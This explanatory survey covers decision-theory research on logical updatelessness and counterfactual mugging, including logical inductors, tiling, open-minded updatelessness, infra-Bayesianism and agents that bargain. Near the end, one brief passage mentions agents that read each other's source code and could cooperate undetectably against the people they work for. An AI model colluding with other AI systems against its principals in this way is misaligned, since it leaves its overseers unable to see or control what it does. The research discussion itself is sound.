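Soares and Fallenstein lacked both a satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty and an account of what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. They thought progress on the first might help with the second. Logical inductors largely supplied the theory of logical uncertainty in 2016, but decision theorists soon found they needed more. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* addresses two obstacles that Garrabrant had identified: reasoning sensibly about actions the agent doesn't take, and being updateless about logic. Policy selection got around both in many puzzles, but *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes it as unlikely to yield the insights of a real solution. By 2018, *Doubts about Updatelessness* questioned whether anyone could achieve updatelessness in full generality. *Embedded Agency* then listed the problem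 of handing control to a better reasoner among the program's open questions.

Soto and Demski tried again in 2023, adding conditions to logical induction so that they could define an updateless agent on top of it. One aim of Soto's research report on the work was a tiling result, but Demski and colleagues later wrote that the work produced no tiling theorem and that its version of updateless decision theory was "not a very good one".

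The main difficulty was that an inductor's early beliefs were poor. Demski and colleagues use a game with a biased coin to show how an updateless agent should cope with a bad prior. Every bias is equally likely at the start, and you see some practice tosses before the one that counts. On heads Omega asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if it predicts you would have paid.

Suppose you see ten heads in ten practice tosses, which raises the probability of heads to 11/12. If Omega imagines you seeing those same ten tosses, paying is worth −10 × 11/12 + 100 × 1/12, or about −83 cents, so you should refuse. If Omega instead averages over all the practice results you might have seen, you should pay regardless of what you saw, because the average coin is fair. You should use the practice tosses only if Omega holds them fixed, as with the hint in *Doubts about Updatelessness*.

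Demski and colleagues want an agent that treats its calculations this way, updating on them unless it has a good reason not to. In the mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime, quick tests for small factors would correspond to the practice tosses. An agent that updated on these tests could correct much of the error in a bad early prior and still ignore the final answer.

Nobody has built such an agent. Demski and colleagues conjecture that it would need several additions to logical induction. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat modified the inductor so that its changes of belief again look like Bayesian updates, which would give the agent an earlier state to return to. Soto suggested that an agent that believes a general law should also believe each instance of it, even when the sentence stating that instance is too long for the inductor to have assigned it a probability. A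 further condition would make expected values add up properly. Demski and colleagues present all of this as preliminary.

### Who is still working on it?

Demski knew of no other past tiling researcher still working on the problem when writing *Seeking Collaborators* in late 2024. Eisenstat had a limited tiling result for agents based on logical inductors, and Demski thought this area offered the easiest new theorems. Four people joined the project in spring 2025, and two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*.

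The January 2026 *Understanding Trust project update* described a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The earlier paper treated self-modification as a special class of actions whose effects were certain, while the new one gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. Demski placed most of his hopes for 2026 in Eisenstat's theory of how concepts form. In February, *Coherent Care* still left open which mathematical truths a prior should contain.

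Demski has also pursued a compromise. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong entry that Demski edited in May 2026, describes agents that may revise some of the probabilities they use to judge policies, without updating on everything they learn. Such an agent might correct a mistaken belief about how predictors work but keep its even odds on the digit. Someone still has to decide which revisions to allow. Soto thinks the trade-off between learning and commitment remains, and that open-minded agents only explore which partial commitments look safest given what we currently believe. A defender replied that it seems arbitrary to expect the approach to do harm if you know of no specific reason why it would.

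### Updating on calculations but not on observations

Some researchers would accept a weaker form of updatelessness. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed that agents should be updateless about what they observe but update on what they calculate. Such an agent pays when a coin lands tails, and also when Omega reports a digit that the agent can't check. It refuses if it has calculated that the digit is even.

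The commenter's main reason was that this agent never has an incentive to avoid thinking clearly, so it wouldn't rush to commit before it understood its situation. It would do poorly in a world with many logical muggings, but if it foresaw one, it could commit to paying before doing the calculation, perhaps by building another agent that would pay. At even odds, that commitment has an expected value of $4,950.

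One of Soto's objections is that calculation and observation may not be clearly distinct, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued about truths of logic and truths of fact. Suppose the agent runs a program on somebody else's computer and reads "8" off the screen. If that counts as an observation, the agent should still pay. If it then repeats the calculation in its own memory, it should refuse, even though it has learned nothing new about the digit. The commenter saw no difficulty in principle, because a designer can specify the agent's observation channel and count everything else the agent works out as calculation. That rule is definite, but it makes the agent's decision depend on where the calculation is run.

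Soto also pointed out that the agent has to decide whether to commit before it has thought much, so it may make a bad commitment. The commenter accepted this, saying that the commitment was meant to fix only some situations, and that losing some value in the others seemed better than the problems caused by being updateless about logic.

### Updating on everything

An agent could also update on physical coins, and then it would not need to treat them differently from logical ones. *Coherent Care* discusses a view that Demski understands the philosopher Daniel Herrmann to hold, on which updateless and updating theories answer different questions, the first about the best policy and the second about the best action. You can agree that people who pay Omega do better on average and still keep your $100, because you are now choosing an action. An agent that reasons this way refuses to pay whether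 the coin is physical or logical, and it needs no prior over mathematics.

Demski objects that advising an agent to keep the $100 makes its decisions conflict with each other. If you would have paid somebody this morning to make sure that you hand over the money this afternoon, then keeping it goes against what you wanted this morning.

But Demski allows that some agents could refuse to pay without conflict. An agent may be uncertain about what it should care about, and how the coin lands may be part of that uncertainty. Such an agent wants money in the real world, whichever world that turns out to be, and never wanted to help the other one. If every fact bears on what the agent cares about in this way, it should update on everything. Someone who thinks that a world with a different digit never deserved any concern could treat the digit as a fact of this kind. Demski hadn't worked out the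 details of this idea.

Philosophers also describe an updating agent that never breaks a plan. This *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will do later and adopts only plans that it will carry out. It foresees that it will refuse Omega, so it never plans to pay. One commenter on Soto's post pointed out that this agent is consistent in the standard sense. Dai answered that before the coin lands, the agent would still, if it could, rewrite itself into one that pays. The commenter agreed that a sophisticated chooser may prefer a different way of choosing, but asked Soto whether that kind of instability is a fault.

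### Letting the source code depend on the choice

Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020) addresses a different part of the problem. Suppose you are a robot with source code A, and running A shows that it pays. Asking what would have happened if you had refused seems to require an impossible world in which A refuses. Taylor suggests that in the world where you refuse, you have different source code, so that world contains no contradiction.

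This helps with the $5 and the $10, because an agent that takes the $5 can consider a world in which its program takes the $10 without having to conclude that it would get nothing there. But the programmer wrote the source code before the agent chose, so it is odd to treat the code as depending on the choice.

The suggestion helps less with the mugging. It lets you compare paying with refusing, but the digit is even in both cases, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing $0. You would have to imagine an odd digit to give the prize any weight, and changing your source code doesn't change the digits of pi.

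*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a related approach. Its agent treats possible universes as programs that contain the agent, and it is uncertain which universe it inhabits and which policy it is running. It can therefore treat its own action as evidence about what similar agents will do, without asking what would happen if a fixed program gave a different output. The paper argues that this captures some of the core intuitions of functional decision theory. But the agent judges single actions by their expected consequences given what it has already seen. An agent following evidential decision theory does the same and refuses to pay in the ordinary mugging, so this agent would presumably refuse in both versions.

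### Testing advice by its results

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer define rationality for an agent that faces a long series of decisions and doesn't know all of logic. Each time, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. Its advisers are simple programs, called hypotheses, that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

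- Its estimates can't exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing its advice, and may ignore it only if its record in those tests is bad enough.

Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between 40 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of pi is even. Half of the digits are even, and no efficient program can tell which. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and predicts an average payoff of 49 cents will hold up, because the tickets pay at least that much on average, so the agent can't keep choosing the 40 cents. A hypothesis that predicts 60 cents will fail when tested. The agent learns to value the ticket at 50 cents, as it would a ticket on a fair coin.

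Such an agent can learn from the options it takes without working out what the others would have led to. If somebody lets it commit to a policy before it can calculate the digit, it can learn that committing to pay is worth $4,950 on average. But once it has calculated that the digit is even and Omega asks for the money, a hypothesis that recommends paying can accurately predict only a loss of $100, while one that recommends refusing can predict $0. The prizes arrive in other rounds, where the agent had nothing to choose, so they don't count in favor of paying. The agent gives sensible odds on digits it can't calculate, but has no reason to go back to those odds once it has calculated them.

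### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism is the only one of these approaches whose inventors claim to have solved counterfactual mugging. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alex Appel, explained it in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might see, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. For example, it may require every even-numbered bit in a sequence to be 0 and place no constraint on the odd-numbered bits. Formally, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit this description, and the agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case.

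The agent models Omega by leaving Omega's prediction unspecified and supposing that the agent would receive infinite utility if a prediction turned out false. This fits everything the agent sees, because Omega's predictions never turn out false. The table applies the method to Nesov's stakes and a fair coin.

| Policy | Omega predicted "pay" | Omega predicted "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
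| Pay on tails | +$4,950 | Infinite | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | Infinite | $0 | $0 |

A false prediction is never the worst case, so the agent plans as if Omega will be right, and pays.

The agent can also update after seeing tails without changing its decision. Alongside its new beliefs, it keeps the probability it gave to tails, which is 0.5, and a constant for its expected winnings from heads. If Omega predicted "pay", that constant is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, so paying is still worth $5,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

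Kosoy states the claim for a physical coin and says that infra-Bayesianism solves at least "a very large class" of such problems. The method needs a condition called *pseudo-causality*, which rules out problems where the outcome depends on what you would do in a situation that has no chance of happening. The condition fails, for example, when both of Newcomb's boxes are clear and Omega's decision depends on what you would do on seeing a full box. If Omega wrongly predicts that you would take both and leaves the box empty, you never see a full box, so you can't show that the prediction was wrong.

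A digit that the agent already knows causes the same problem. If the agent is certain that the digit is odd, Omega will never ask for the money, so nothing can disprove a prediction that the agent would refuse. The worst case for an agent that would pay is then $0, the same as for one that would refuse. If the agent is certain that the digit is even, paying costs $100. Kosoy's solution therefore doesn't work for a digit that the agent's hypotheses already settle.

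The infra-Bayesian method probably carries over to a long series of muggings on digits that the agent can't compute, since those look like coin tosses. Kosoy has also proposed letting an agent treat the result of running a program as an observation, which could extend the method to more digits. Even then, the method works only if the agent's hypotheses leave the digit undetermined. An agent with suitable uncertainty about the digit can stay committed to a policy, but infra-Bayesianism doesn't determine how much mathematics the agent's hypotheses should contain at the start.

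### Would such cases be common?

If logical muggings almost never happen, a theory that refuses to pay in them loses very little. The straight bet from earlier gives a rough idea of how rare they would have to be. Suppose an agent faces a mix of muggings and straight bets at the usual stakes, and must either always use the digit or always ignore it. Ignoring the digit earns $4,950 in every game, while using it earns $5,000 in a bet and nothing in a mugging. Ignoring it is better if more than one game in a hundred is a mugging. With a smaller prize or a costlier mistake, muggings would have to be more frequent for ignoring the digit to be better.

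The commenter who wanted to update on calculations saw no reason to expect many logical muggings. Soto agreed that nobody is likely to meet Omega, but thought that equivalent situations might arise when several agents bargain, because some priors will lead them to commit before they have thought much. The commenter asked for a realistic case in which logical updatelessness would help. Soto's bargaining examples seemed to show instead that it could lead agents into terrible decisions. Soto didn't have time to answer fully.

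Dai's example of two people building an AI together comes closer to what the commenter asked for, because their early bargain holds only if the AI keeps to it after doing the calculations. But they could also write the bargain into the AI's goals, which doesn't require a general theory of logical updatelessness.

Predictors of AI behavior could be common. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI whose programmers know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. Levine discusses agents that can read each other's source code and might therefore cooperate in ways that people can neither match nor detect, including against the people they work for. But a logical mugging also requires the predictor to reward an agent for what it would have done if a calculation had come out differently.

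Soto and Yudkowsky disagree about how well very intelligent agents would bargain. As Soto describes Yudkowsky's view, such agents would be clever enough to avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone. Soto replies that intelligence helps most with tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go. Beating a copy of yourself doesn't get easier as you improve, and bargaining may be similar, because smarter agents also find better ways to take a larger share.

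There may be ways to make bargaining safer without deciding who should be updateless about what. Levine describes work by Oesterheld and Conitzer on agents that bargain for other people. Those people can sometimes change their agents' available actions and incentives so that none of the people ends up worse off, whatever the agents would have done in the original game. They can then gain from the change without predicting whether their agents will commit early or think first.
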